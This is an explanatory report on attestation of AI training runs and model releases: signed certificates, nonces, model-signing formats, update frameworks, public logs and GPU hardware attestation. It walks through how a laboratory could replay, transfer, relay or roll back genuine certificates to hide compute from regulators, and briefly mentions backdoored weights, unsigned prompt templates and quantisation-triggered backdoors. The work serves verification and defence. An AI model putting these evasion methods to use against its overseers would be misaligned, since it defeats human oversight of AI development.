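# Replay-resistant attestation of AI training runs and model releases

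## What a training or release certificate says, and how it can be misused

An attestation is a signed statement about what a machine, program or organisation did or is. AI developers can use attestations to prove things about a model to people who did not watch them build it. A regulator may want to know how much computation went into the model, a customer which data the developer used, and another state whether anyone approved the release. A run certificate is an attestation about one training run, such as its code, data, compute or resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A release certificate is an attestation about one released model, such as who published it or that a regulator approved it. The issuer signs the certificate, the holder (usually the developer) presents it, and the verifier checks it and acts on the result.

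A training or release certificate is a computer file, so anyone who has it can copy it perfectly. Much of the difficulty comes from people presenting genuine certificates in the wrong place, at the wrong time or too often.

Suppose a laboratory finishes training run A in March 2026, and an issuer everyone trusts signs a certificate for it. The certificate accurately lists the code and data, gives the compute as 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and identifies the resulting weights. The laboratory then presents this certificate as if it described another run, B, which took 3 × 10^25 operations. This hides that B exceeds a threshold in the EU's AI Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and puts extra duties on its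 developer. A year later, when a regulator asks about the last twelve months of training, the laboratory shows A's certificate again. It also shows the certificate to two regulators in different countries, each of whom has asked what the laboratory's chips in that country did in the spring of 2026. Each regulator counts 8 × 10^24 operations as accounted for. Only one run of that size took place, so the laboratory has 8 × 10^24 operations' worth of chip time left for undeclared work.

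Nobody in this story forges anything.

### What a valid signature proves

A certificate has to identify files that may run to terabytes, and it does so with digests. A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string from it, the digest, often 256 bits long. Change a single weight in the model and the digest comes out completely different. The whole construction depends on nobody being able to find two different files with the same digest. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a prototype system for run certificates, write the assumption as

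Pr[finding x ≠ y with H(x) = H(y)] ≤ negl(λ)

where H is the hash function, λ is a security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys and digests) and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. The bound covers any attacker whose computing time is itself polynomial in λ.

For signatures the issuer needs a pair of keys. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the division of labour: the issuer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, while anyone may know the public key and check signatures with it. Usually the issuer hashes the message first and signs the digest. In symbols, for a message m,

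σ = Sign(private key, H(m))

and the verifier computes Verify(public key, m, σ), which comes out as valid or invalid. A valid result proves that someone with the issuer's private key signed exactly these bytes. NIST adds that the recipient can take the signed message to a third party as evidence of who signed it. This is useful in a dispute, and it also means that a certificate works just as well in the hands of people the issuer never had in mind.

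The signature check takes only a key, a message and a signature as inputs. It doesn't use the current time, the identity of whoever presents the message, or any record of earlier presentations. It therefore gives the same result no matter how often, where or when the same message is presented.

A signer can put any date in a message. In guidance on the timeliness of signatures, NIST (2009) pointed out that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the verifier has grounds to trust it. The guidance gave two remedies, a timestamp from a trusted authority and data that the verifier supplies for inclusion in the message. NIST later proposed withdrawing the document because outside standards bodies had produced more relevant work, and has since withdrawn it (NIST, 2025), but the argument about dates does not depend on the document's status.

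A signature does not make a statement true. An issuer who lies or measures the wrong thing still produces valid signatures, and so does a thief with the issuer's private key. Even an accurate statement can leave out a serious problem. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, note that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that a model shows only after a rare trigger. If the publisher's weights contain a backdoor, the digest will confirm only that the customer has those exact weights.

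### Nonces

The data a verifier supplies is usually a nonce, a value meant for one use. The verifier sends a long random number, the signer includes it in the statement and signs the whole statement, and the verifier checks that the number in the answer is the one it sent. An answer recorded last year contains last year's nonce, so the verifier rejects it. If a verifier sent out a billion random 128-bit nonces, the chance that any two matched would be below one in 10^20. Repeats have to be that rare because a challenge that recurs under the same key allows replay, as NIST warns in its glossary.

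*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the internet standards body IETF, explains that a matching nonce shows the statement was signed after the verifier generated the nonce, but that the values in the statement may be much older. For example, a machine can measure itself at start-up, store the result, and sign it only when a nonce arrives.

This limit is especially serious for training, because run A is over by the time a regulator asks about it. A fresh signature on the old record shows that the signer is still active, but not when the training took place. The laboratory also cannot add a new nonce to a finished certificate, because changing any of its bytes would invalidate the issuer's signature. Someone must either include the nonce when the run begins or sign a new message alongside the old certificate.

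### Four kinds of misuse

| Misuse | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Presenting a genuine certificate or answer again where it should no longer count | The laboratory shows A's certificate a year later, or to a second regulator who counts the same work afresh |
| Transfer | Presenting a genuine certificate for a run, model or holder that the issuer did not issue it for | The laboratory shows A's certificate for run B |
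| Relay | Passing a verifier's live request to another machine and returning that machine's genuine answer | The regulator sends a nonce to the server training B, which forwards it to a server running A's approved code and returns that server's answer |
| Rollback | Presenting an old but genuine version or stored state as the current one | The issuer replaces A's certificate after finding undeclared data, and the laboratory goes on showing the earlier version |

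The usual definitions of replay describe a different attacker. In NIST's glossary entry for *replay attack*, someone captures a message in transit and resends it to gain access they should not have. In the example, the rightful holder is the one replaying and doesn't need to capture anything, so defences against eavesdroppers, such as encrypting the connection, do not prevent it.

Security researchers also use "replay" more broadly. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* classifies attacks by the message's origin and destination, which covers several rows of the table. The narrower sense is more practical for certificates because the rows need different defences. In machine-learning papers, "replay" can also refer to a defence. Liu and Sharma use "replay challenges" to mean re-executing recorded training steps to check them.

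Transfer is probably the easiest of the four to stop. If A's certificate contains the digest of A's weights, a verifier who hashes B's weights gets a different digest and rejects the certificate. Tan and colleagues therefore call claims "non-transferable" once the issuer has tied them to a digest. This protection depends on the verifier hashing the weights itself. A regulator who accepts the laboratory's digest without ever seeing B's weights gains very little.

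A relayed answer passes every test described so far. The signature is valid, the nonce matches and the statement is true of the machine that signed it, but the verifier was asking about a different machine. Detecting this requires a way to tie the answer to the particular server, connection or place in question.

Rollback can deceive a verifier because nothing in an old version shows that a newer one exists. Stored state can be rolled back too. If a chip keeps a count of the permissions it has used, an owner who can restore an earlier copy of its memory can reuse the permissions counted since then. The standard defense is a monotonic counter, a stored number that the hardware allows to increase but never decrease.

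The case of the two regulators is the hardest for either one to detect alone, because each has received one certificate, once, for a run that did happen. They could find out only by comparing what they received, or if the certificate named one of them.

### Certificates to copy and certificates to use up

Some certificates should be reusable. Everyone who downloads a model should be able to check, as often as they like, a public statement that its weights came from a given publisher. Copies of that statement do no harm because it stays true however many people read it. But a permission to carry out one training run, or a claim on a fixed quantity of compute, is valuable because it is scarce, so it has to be consumed when used. The usual tool for this is a one-time token, a signed permission or credential that verifiers should accept only once.

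If a publisher made its release certificate single-use, the first customer's check would succeed and the second's would be refused, even though nothing was wrong. One company could also need the same certificate several times for one model under the gate Tan and colleagues propose, which checks a model's claims before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. Customers would also have to consult a used-token registry, a shared record of tokens already accepted. Offline verifiers, who cannot reach the issuer or a registry when they decide, would be excluded, and the registry's operator would learn who is checking which model. An attacker could also present the certificate first and make it unusable for everyone else. In the related field of device attestation, the IETF treats some reuse as desirable because producing evidence can use a substantial part of a small device's energy.

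The example shows the opposite mistake, which is to let a certificate be reused when it should count only once. A developer could copy a permission for one run to authorise a hundred, or use copied evidence of compute from a single run to account for chips in two countries.

Whether a certificate is copyable or consumable depends on how the verifier uses it, and the same certificate can be used both ways. The laboratory can legitimately show A's certificate to both regulators to establish which data went into the weights. The certificate is misused when both regulators subtract the same 8 × 10^24 operations from the total that the laboratory has to explain. An issuer who expects both uses would do well to sign two documents, a public statement about the weights and a separate receipt for the compute with its own serial number.

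### Limits on who, where and how long

A holder-bound certificate can be used only by someone able to sign with a key named in it. The verifier sends a nonce, the holder signs it with the matching private key, and the verifier checks both that signature and the issuer's. The IETF outlines a similar arrangement, in which a device receives a signed result about itself and later presents it to someone else. The existing result can't contain the second party's nonce, so the device signs the nonce separately, and the earlier result confirms that the device can sign. Holder binding stops a rival who has copied the laboratory's file, but it stops none of the laboratory's own three tricks, because the laboratory has the key and can lend it along with the certificate if it is willing to.

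Verifier-bound certificates are valid only at the verifier they name. If A's compute receipt names the first regulator, the second will refuse it. The issuer must therefore know in advance where the holder will present the certificate, and must keep records so that it doesn't sign a second receipt for the same work naming another regulator. The named regulator must also record which receipts it has already accepted. This binding is unsuitable for a public statement about weights, which anyone should be able to verify.

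Verifiers can also refuse a certificate because it is used, expired or revoked, three conditions that people easily run together. They depend on knowledge held in different places:

- A certificate is used once a verifier has accepted it, so somebody must keep a record of acceptances, and all the verifiers who matter must be able to see it.
- A certificate has expired when the date written in it has passed. Any verifier with a trustworthy clock can establish this alone, even offline.
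- A certificate is revoked when the issuer withdraws it early, whether or not anyone has used it. The verifier can only learn this from the issuer or from someone who passes the news on.

Any of these can hold without the others. A one-year expiry date on A's certificate would stop the laboratory from using it after a year, but not from showing it a thousand times before then. The certificate's content would still be true after expiry, since run A did produce those weights, but the verifier would no longer be willing to rely on it.

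### What exists in 2026

The parts of this field that serve ordinary commerce are in use, but most of those that would serve regulators are not. Developers have working tools for signing releases. Tan and colleagues list Sigstore, a public signing service for software, among the reference practices for build systems, and propose using it for claims about models. They also report that developers rarely tie training and release claims cryptographically to the files they describe. Theirs is a position paper without measurements, so "rarely" is their judgement.

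Server attestation is a commercial product that cloud companies use to reassure customers who share machines with strangers. Ansari describes Nvidia's H100 chip as having keys fused in at manufacture, a start-up process that checks signed firmware, and remote attestation. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between this technology and hardware that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

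Run certificates have reached the prototype stage. In April 2026 Ansari rated cryptographic proof of training as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Liu and Sharma published a prototype in September, with tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and a public website where developers can submit runs. With the prototype, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long. That seems enough to call the April rating out of date for small models, but it is little evidence about frontier runs or developers with a state's resources.

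Compute receipts and chip licences are further off. Ansari says on-chip metering of compute and licence-based off-switches both still need research, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the wider set of tools that states might use to check on each other.

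The law has so far created little demand for these certificates. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them. The US reporting rule, part of a 2023 executive order, was revoked by a new order in January 2025, and British pre-release testing depends on agreement with developers. Ansari describes no duty to produce a single-use certificate for a run or release. The survey dates from April 2026 and covers only these three jurisdictions, so later rules, or rules elsewhere, could differ.

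## Signed model releases: tying a statement to one set of weights

The simplest release certificate is a publisher's signed statement that certain weights are its own, and some large companies already issue these routinely. NVIDIA, IBM and Google have all worked with the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software-industry body, introduced in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS puts the signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged, so it works with any model format.

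### Signing and checking a release

Suppose the laboratory wants to publish the weights from run A. The release is a folder with several large weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input. The open-source tool for OMS, called model-signing, can use ordinary keys, but by default it works with Sigstore, the public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and the package's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describe these steps:

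1. The tool hashes every file, computing dᵢ = H(fᵢ) for files f₁ to fₙ.
2. It lists the file names pᵢ with their digests: M = ((p₁, d₁), …, (pₙ, dₙ)).
3. An employee or an automated build server logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the list with the matching private key: σ = Sign(private key, M).
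5. Sigstore enters the signing in a public append-only log and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The laboratory publishes the list, signature, certificate and proof alongside the model.

A user who downloads the folder verifies the certificate, the signature and the log proof. The tool then hashes the files on the user's own disk and accepts the model only if

H(fᵢ′) = dᵢ for every i

where fᵢ′ is the file that arrived.

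The user also has to tell the tool which identity to expect. Otherwise the check is nearly worthless, because anyone with a Google account can produce a valid signature over a tampered model. For IBM's earlier Granite models, *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the exact address and login service to enter.

Signing a list of file digests has practical advantages over signing one digest of the whole model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that a computer can hash many files in parallel. A user who needs only one of several file formats can also check just those files. The publisher can still compute a single root digest over the list, which other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

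The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates, the small files that arrange a user's input before it reaches the model. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents this attack, but the paper finds that open model hubs rarely do so.

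CoSAI recommends that users verify a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing a model while it downloads added under 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. With either method, someone with access to the server could still change the files between the check and their use.

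### Who signs and who checks

The model-signing package was still listed as alpha software when it reached version 1.1.1 in October 2025. Red Hat offers its own build as a technology preview, and version 1.0.1 appeared in April on PyPI (2026), the main index of Python packages. IBM also calls its model signing experimental.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users check these models against an NVIDIA certificate instead of a Sigstore login. NVIDIA instructs users to download this certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model. An attacker who controls NGC could replace both, so users who download both afresh each time get little protection from such an attack.

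OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement, which Google prototyped for its model-sharing site Kaggle. The site signs each upload automatically under the uploader's identity. Uploaders don't have to sign models themselves, but they have to trust the site not to sign anything else in their name.

Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin reports that operators of KServe, a widely used system for running models on server clusters, still have to set up signature checks on model downloads by hand. Models usually arrive from an address whose contents can change, and nothing compares them with a digest. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the component that downloads the model, but KServe had not adopted the proposal when the paper appeared.

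### Adding statements about training

An OMS signature shows who signed a set of files, but not how the files were produced. CoSAI separates three kinds of claim: that a model has a given digest, that a stated process produced it from stated inputs, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. In each case, the verifier decides whether to trust the identity behind the claim, and can stop trusting that identity if the signer turns out to have lied.

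In-toto, an open format for statements about software, can carry all three. An in-toto statement has a subject, one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, whatever the issuer asserts about them. OMS uses this format, with the model's files as subjects and so far very little in the predicate. To make a run certificate, an issuer writes a second statement with the same digest as its subject and puts details of the run in the predicate. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, gives two reasons for keeping such records: users can check whether the builder did what they expected, and other people can repeat the build.

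Tan and colleagues propose a fairly full set of claims. The training claims cover the data and code, the software environment, the training settings, the type of chip, the run's start and end times, and digests of its logs and outputs. The release claims concern safe use. They cover the model's name and digest, whether its file format can run hidden code when someone opens it, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs.

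The gate Tan and colleagues propose would admit, quarantine or block a model depending on these claims. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can execute code. The gate scans the model, quarantines it and records what is missing. The publisher could then repackage it or supply a signature. The gate is still a design, and Tan and colleagues have planned but not yet run tests on compromised packages, known malicious models and models with backdoors.

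In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a working prototype of the part that issues run certificates. Developers give a model, a dataset and settings to a training platform, which runs the job. The platform then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the digests in an in-toto statement and signs it, together with an inventory of everything that went into the model. Developers can use only approved workflows, because their own code could interfere with the record. So far, these workflows handle only classification and regression in TensorFlow.

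Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average in the tests, whether training took 13 seconds or 231, so the overhead fell from about 3% of the training time to under 0.2%. These were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card, and the timing tests varied only the length of training. Hashing takes longer as files grow, so records will take longer to produce for models of hundreds of gigabytes, although Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that hashing need not be a serious obstacle at that size.

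The prototype's main weakness is that the platform signs every record with the same key pair. A public log is still future work, so an operator, or a thief with the key, could sign two different records for the same weights and show them to different people. A digest also can't prove that the listed data produced the weights. Verifiers have to trust the platform on that point, and proving it by other means is a separate problem.

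### How far "non-transferable" goes

Tan and colleagues call claims tied to a digest "non-transferable", which is accurate in the sense that the claims can't be transferred to other weights, such as those from run B. But anyone who copies A's weights can copy the certificate with them, and every check will succeed.

Anyone who has a model's weights can present a certificate that contains only their digest. This does no harm if the certificate only states the model's origin, but it can if the certificate grants an approval. Suppose a regulator signs such a certificate to approve model A for supervised use by hospital researchers. A company that has obtained the weights could show the same certificate for a consumer app. To prevent this, the regulator would have to bind the certificate to its holder and write the permitted purpose into it for verifiers to check.

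Because OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, a rival can also delete the laboratory's signature and sign the same weights itself, and both signatures are valid. CoSAI says signing protects intellectual property because nobody can pass off a model as the work of a producer who signs everything. That prevents a rival from impersonating the producer, but not from claiming the producer's model as its own. An earlier entry in a public log would help the laboratory show that it signed first, though signing first doesn't prove that it trained the model.

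Digests work poorly for warnings about a model. If a regulator publishes a warning about model A's digest, someone can change a single weight and get a completely different digest while leaving the model's behaviour practically the same. The warning then no longer applies to the altered model. A's favourable certificates don't apply either, so a verifier who requires a valid approval will catch the change, but one who only checks a list of forbidden digests will not.

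### Quantised and fine-tuned models

The same sensitivity causes trouble for honest users, because many of them run a quantised copy instead of the weights the publisher signed. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes every weight file, and therefore the digest. If a hobbyist downloads a 4-bit version of model A, the laboratory's certificate will not verify against it, even if the conversion was done honestly.

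The person who made the quantised copy can sign it, but that only establishes who made it. As Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, put it, a cheating converter can sign a backdoored copy just as validly. To connect the copy with the original, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantised file, W the full-precision weights, θ the recipe (which parts get how many bits), C the calibration data that guide the rounding, M the tokenizer and other accompanying data, and E the software and hardware that did the work. If the converter signs a record of all these inputs, anyone can recompute Q.

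Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model hub Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, and found 198 suitable for checking. None of the 198 recorded the environment E, partly because GGUF has no field for it, so none met their standard. This result measures record-keeping and doesn't mean the files are impossible to reproduce. For 148 of the 198, the source weights and calibration data were available by the study's more generous test.

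The environment matters because processors round differently. Some compute a·b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results occasionally differ in the last digit, which can change the scale the conversion assigns to a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published descriptions alone. Once they supplied the rounding setting and, where needed, the exact recipe, they reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

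This looks fixable for recent software. In a further test of four quantisation types, turning off the combined operation gave identical files on both platforms, and the change in model quality was too small to distinguish from zero. The calibration data are harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed them for one model from the same text and got slightly different values, which altered 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights (tensors). The converter therefore has to publish the exact calibration file and include its digest in the signed record.

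Even if the reconstruction is perfect, only part of the original certificate applies to Q. If Q really came from W, statements about W's training data remain true as part of Q's history. Test results may not hold for Q, because quantisation can change behaviour. An attacker can even prepare full-precision weights that seem harmless but become harmful after an honest conversion. Liu and Tsai state that their method cannot detect this attack.

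Fine-tuning changes the weights, and repeating it takes much more compute than repeating a conversion. CoSAI addresses this with a chain in which the person who fine-tunes the model signs the new files and refers back to the original. The chain shows only declared ancestors, so a developer who starts from weights with an awkward history can leave them out, and the omission can't be detected from the new digest.

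Fine-tuning can also change a model without invalidating its old certificate. Developers often save the changes in a small separate file called an adapter, which the software combines with the original weights when the model runs. The original files still match their digests, but the combined model may behave quite differently. A verifier who wants to know what is running has to check the adapter as well.

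### Withdrawn releases that still verify

Suppose the laboratory releases version 1 of model A in March, discovers a serious flaw and replaces it with version 2 in June. Version 1 still passes every check, because its files match their digests and its signature and log proof are still valid. Sigstore designed the scheme so that users could verify a model at any time, even after the signing certificate had expired. The certificate's short life limits when someone can sign with it, but not how long users will accept the signature.

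Linux distributors ran into this problem years earlier. In *A Look in the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues examined ten package managers, the programs that download and install software, and found weaknesses in all of them. A malicious mirror (a server that hosts copies for a distributor) could offer an old package that had a known security hole but still carried a genuine signature. It could also keep serving an old list of packages so that users never learned of a fix. To test how easily an attacker could run a mirror, the researchers applied to five distributions using false credentials, and all five accepted them.

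Cappos and others later developed The Update Framework (TUF), which addresses this with four kinds of signed file. Each has a version number and an expiry date.

| File | What it contains | How often the publisher signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys to trust for each kind of file | Rarely |
| Targets | Digests and sizes of the releases on offer | When releases change |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets files | When releases change |
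| Timestamp | The current version number of the snapshot | Very often, for example daily |

The user's software stores the highest version number v it has seen for each file. It accepts a new copy, with version number v′ and expiry date t, only if the signature is valid and

v′ ≥ v and current time < t

Suppose a user's software has downloaded snapshot 41, which leads to a list containing only version 2 of model A. If a mirror now offers snapshot 38, from before the withdrawal, the software rejects it. A mirror could also keep serving the old list to users whose software hasn't received the new one. But the old list's timestamp file will expire, and the mirror can't sign another. If each timestamp lasts a day, the mirror can hide the withdrawal for a day at most. A newly installed copy of the software has no stored version numbers, so only the expiry dates protect it from old lists.

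An offline verifier benefits less from this. It can keep using the last list it downloaded until the timestamp expires, provided its clock is right. After that, it must either refuse a release that may be good or accept one the publisher may have withdrawn. Longer expiry periods make offline use easier but give old releases more time to circulate.

TUF also protects only people who consult the list. Sigstore uses it to deliver the keys for checking signatures, as Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* mentions, but that doesn't establish whether a model is current. Neither NVIDIA's nor IBM's published instructions include such a check. Kliukovkin proposes a more modest measure, in which the operator writes the expected digest into the deployment settings. A server set to expect version 2 will then reject version 1, but a server still set to version 1 will keep accepting it until someone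 updates the setting.

TUF guards mainly against malicious mirrors and network attackers who alter files, substitute old ones or hold back new ones. A regulator may be more worried about the publisher. If the laboratory controls the list, it can put version 1 back on it under a higher version number. A list of approved releases would need a signature from the regulator or another independent body, and inspectors would have to fetch it themselves instead of accepting the laboratory's copy. (A publisher that uses one long-lived signing certificate could also withdraw the certificate, at the cost of invalidating its sound releases as well.)

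### What a public log adds

If verifiers reject any statement without a proof from Sigstore's log, an issuer has to leave an entry that others can find, even for a statement it gives privately to one regulator. If the laboratory signs a statement for the first regulator saying that run A used licensed data, and a different one for the second, anyone watching the log for the laboratory's identity will see two entries. An entry may contain only a digest of the statement, so the observer may still have to ask for the text.

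However, someone has to watch the log, and Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for signatures under their identity that they did not make. Monitoring would not necessarily expose an attacker who takes over the publisher's normal release process. In 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that the project's own release process produced the first malicious releases, with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen password-like token. Those releases had no attestations, which helped investigators tell the two groups apart.

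The log does not prevent replay, because it records when someone signs a certificate but not when anyone presents it. The laboratory can show A's certificate and its log proof to a hundred verifiers, and all of them will get the same valid result. Preventing a second use would require a registry of used tokens. Ordinary release certificates don't need one, so any number of verifiers can check the same model without coordinating.

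They can also do it offline, thanks to the way the log arranges its entries. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root digest remains, which the log signs. Take a log with four entries whose digests are h₁ to h₄. To prove that the third entry is there, the log supplies h₄ and h₁₂, the combined digest of the first two. The verifier computes h₃ from the entry and then

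h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and compares the result with the signed root. The proof grows very slowly with the log: for a billion entries it needs about 30 digests, or roughly one kilobyte. The verifier needs no connection as long as it already has the log's public key and the publisher has supplied the proof with the model.

An offline verifier can't tell whether other people see the same log. A dishonest operator could keep two versions, each with its own signed root, and put the laboratory's second statement only in the version it shows to the second regulator. To catch this, verifiers must compare roots or rely on independent witnesses who sign each root after checking that entries have only been added to the log, never changed or removed.

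Much current signing lacks these benefits. The tool creates log entries when publishers sign through Sigstore, but NVIDIA's documented checks use its own certificate and involve no log proof. IBM used Sigstore for its models up to Granite 4.2, but from Granite 5.0 it has users verify against a conventional certificate from the commercial issuer DigiCert.

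## Hardware attestation of AI servers: proving that an answer is fresh

A user can check a signed release years after it was signed, but a regulator who wants to know what a server is running today needs an answer that the laboratory could not have recorded earlier. Some AI servers can provide one using confidential computing. The hardware isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software, and signs statements about what it has loaded.

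### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to check one of the laboratory's servers, which has an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* sets out the parties involved in checking the GPU, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual checks. Together they give this sequence:

1. The regulator generates a random nonce n and sends it to the server.
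2. The server's software passes n to the GPU. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with a list of measurements, m₁ to mₖ, and signs the report with its own private key. A measurement is a digest of something the machine has loaded, in this case the GPU's driver and its firmware.
3. The server sends the report along with the GPU's key certificates. Unlike run and release certificates, these only confirm whose key is whose, in a chain that leads from the GPU's key back to NVIDIA. The verifier checks each link and its expiry date, and asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
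4. The verifier checks the report's signature with the GPU's public key, and compares the nonce in the report, n′, with the one requested.
5. The verifier fetches reference values, r₁ to rₖ, which are the measurements that genuine copies of this driver and firmware should produce. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that supplies them explains that NVIDIA generates these values when it builds each version. NVIDIA signs them, so the verifier has more signatures to check.
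6. The verifier issues a verdict, with details such as whether someone has switched on the GPU's debugging facilities.

Leaving out the certificate chain, the regulator accepts the GPU only if

n′ = n, Verify(public key, report, σ) = valid, and mᵢ = rᵢ for every i

The revocation query in step 3 has its own nonce. Without it, the laboratory could intercept the query and return an answer from before NVIDIA revoked the key.

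The regulator can run these checks on its own computer or send the evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a signed result. A laboratory could also use the service and forward the result. In that case the regulator has to compare the nonce in the result with n, because the service may have checked the evidence against a nonce that the laboratory chose.

None of NVIDIA's claims identifies a model, a dataset or an amount of compute, so the processor's evidence has to identify the training program. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Approval of one device doesn't extend to the other. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), which proposes a format for signed receipts about individual model responses, covers only the processor side and forbids anyone to present a receipt as evidence that the GPU was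 in confidential mode. A regulator who needs evidence from both must also establish that both answers came from the same machine, because sending the same nonce to the processor and the GPU shows only that both answers are fresh.

### Nonces, clocks and epochs

The IETF's RATS architecture, also known as RFC 9334, offers three ways to show freshness. With a nonce, the verifier only needs its own clock. It notes when it sent the nonce and accepts the answer if

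t(checked) − t(nonce sent) < D

where D is the longest delay it will tolerate. With a timestamp, the signing device writes the time into its evidence, and the verifier accepts if

t(checked) − t(signed) < D

These two times come from different clocks, so the clocks must roughly agree and D must allow for the difference. The third method uses epoch identifiers and doesn't need synchronised clocks. A trusted service sends everyone a new identifier at intervals, the device includes the latest one in its evidence, and verifiers accept evidence that contains the current identifier.

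| Method | One verifier | Thousands of verifiers | Offline verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | An extra exchange of messages, and memory to store the nonce | The device signs a separate answer for each verifier | Works only if the verifier can question the machine directly |
| Timestamp | No extra exchange, but both clocks must be reliable | One answer serves everyone until it is too old | Works if the verifier has a reliable clock |
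| Epoch identifier | A separate service, which is a lot of machinery for one verifier | One answer serves everyone during the epoch | Fails once the verifier stops receiving identifiers |

Nonces can require many more signed answers than timestamps or epoch identifiers. If 2,000 verifiers each check the same 10,000 GPUs once a day, the GPUs must sign 20 million answers a day with nonces. With timestamps or epoch identifiers, they need to sign only 10,000 if each GPU signs one answer a day for all verifiers to read.

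Shared answers are also easier to misuse. Until a timestamped answer becomes too old, the laboratory can show it to both regulators, or to one of them twice. The second regulator will reject an answer containing the first regulator's nonce. But the laboratory can still get the same GPU to answer each regulator separately, so the regulators can't tell from nonces alone that they have both counted the same chip. They would have to compare the device identifiers in the two reports.

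A timestamp proves that an answer is fresh only if the laboratory cannot change the clock. A laboratory that controlled its server's clock could set it to October while it was still March, collect signed answers from approved software, and present them in October while the server ran something else. With epoch identifiers, freshness depends instead on the network that delivers them. RFC 9334 warns that someone who tampers with the identifiers could keep every participant in the same epoch forever, which would make old evidence look current. Protecting the messages against alteration helps prevent this, and a connection that reveals missing or reordered messages helps against other attacks, but neither stops someone from delaying the identifiers. Standards for these messages are unfinished. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025), which calls the service that distributes the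 identifiers an "Epoch Bell", was still an IETF draft in July 2026.

An offline verifier can still use nonces if it has direct access to the server. An inspector in the data centre can connect a laptop to the server, send a nonce and check the answer without contacting anyone else. NVIDIA supports local verification and lets users keep reference values in ordinary files, which the inspector can bring along. But the laptop can't find out whether NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's key since the laptop was last online. An inspector who only receives a document by post can't use a nonce, because they have no way to send one to the server.

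Many online verifiers can also share one full check if the server presents the first verifier's signed result and signs each later verifier's nonce separately. The later verifiers then rely on the first one's assessment, which may be hours old.

### Who creates the nonce and who compares it

A nonce protects a verifier only if the verifier controls its creation and checks that it comes back. *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, July 2026), an IETF working group draft, assigns these tasks for one common case, in which a device asks a certificate authority to certify a new key and includes evidence about itself in the request.

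The authority supplies the nonce, which it either generates or obtains from a verifier. The nonce needs at least 64 bits of randomness, and the authority must never reuse it. The device must put the nonce inside the signed evidence, because otherwise anyone could attach a new nonce to old evidence. The authority's side then checks that the nonce in the evidence matches the one supplied. The authority treats the evidence as opaque and may leave a verifier to read it, so it must track which nonce belongs to which request. The draft does this with a shared session or transaction number.

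The device must not create its own nonce, because it could then sign answers in advance. Tsyrulnikov also requires the party checking freshness to supply the nonce.

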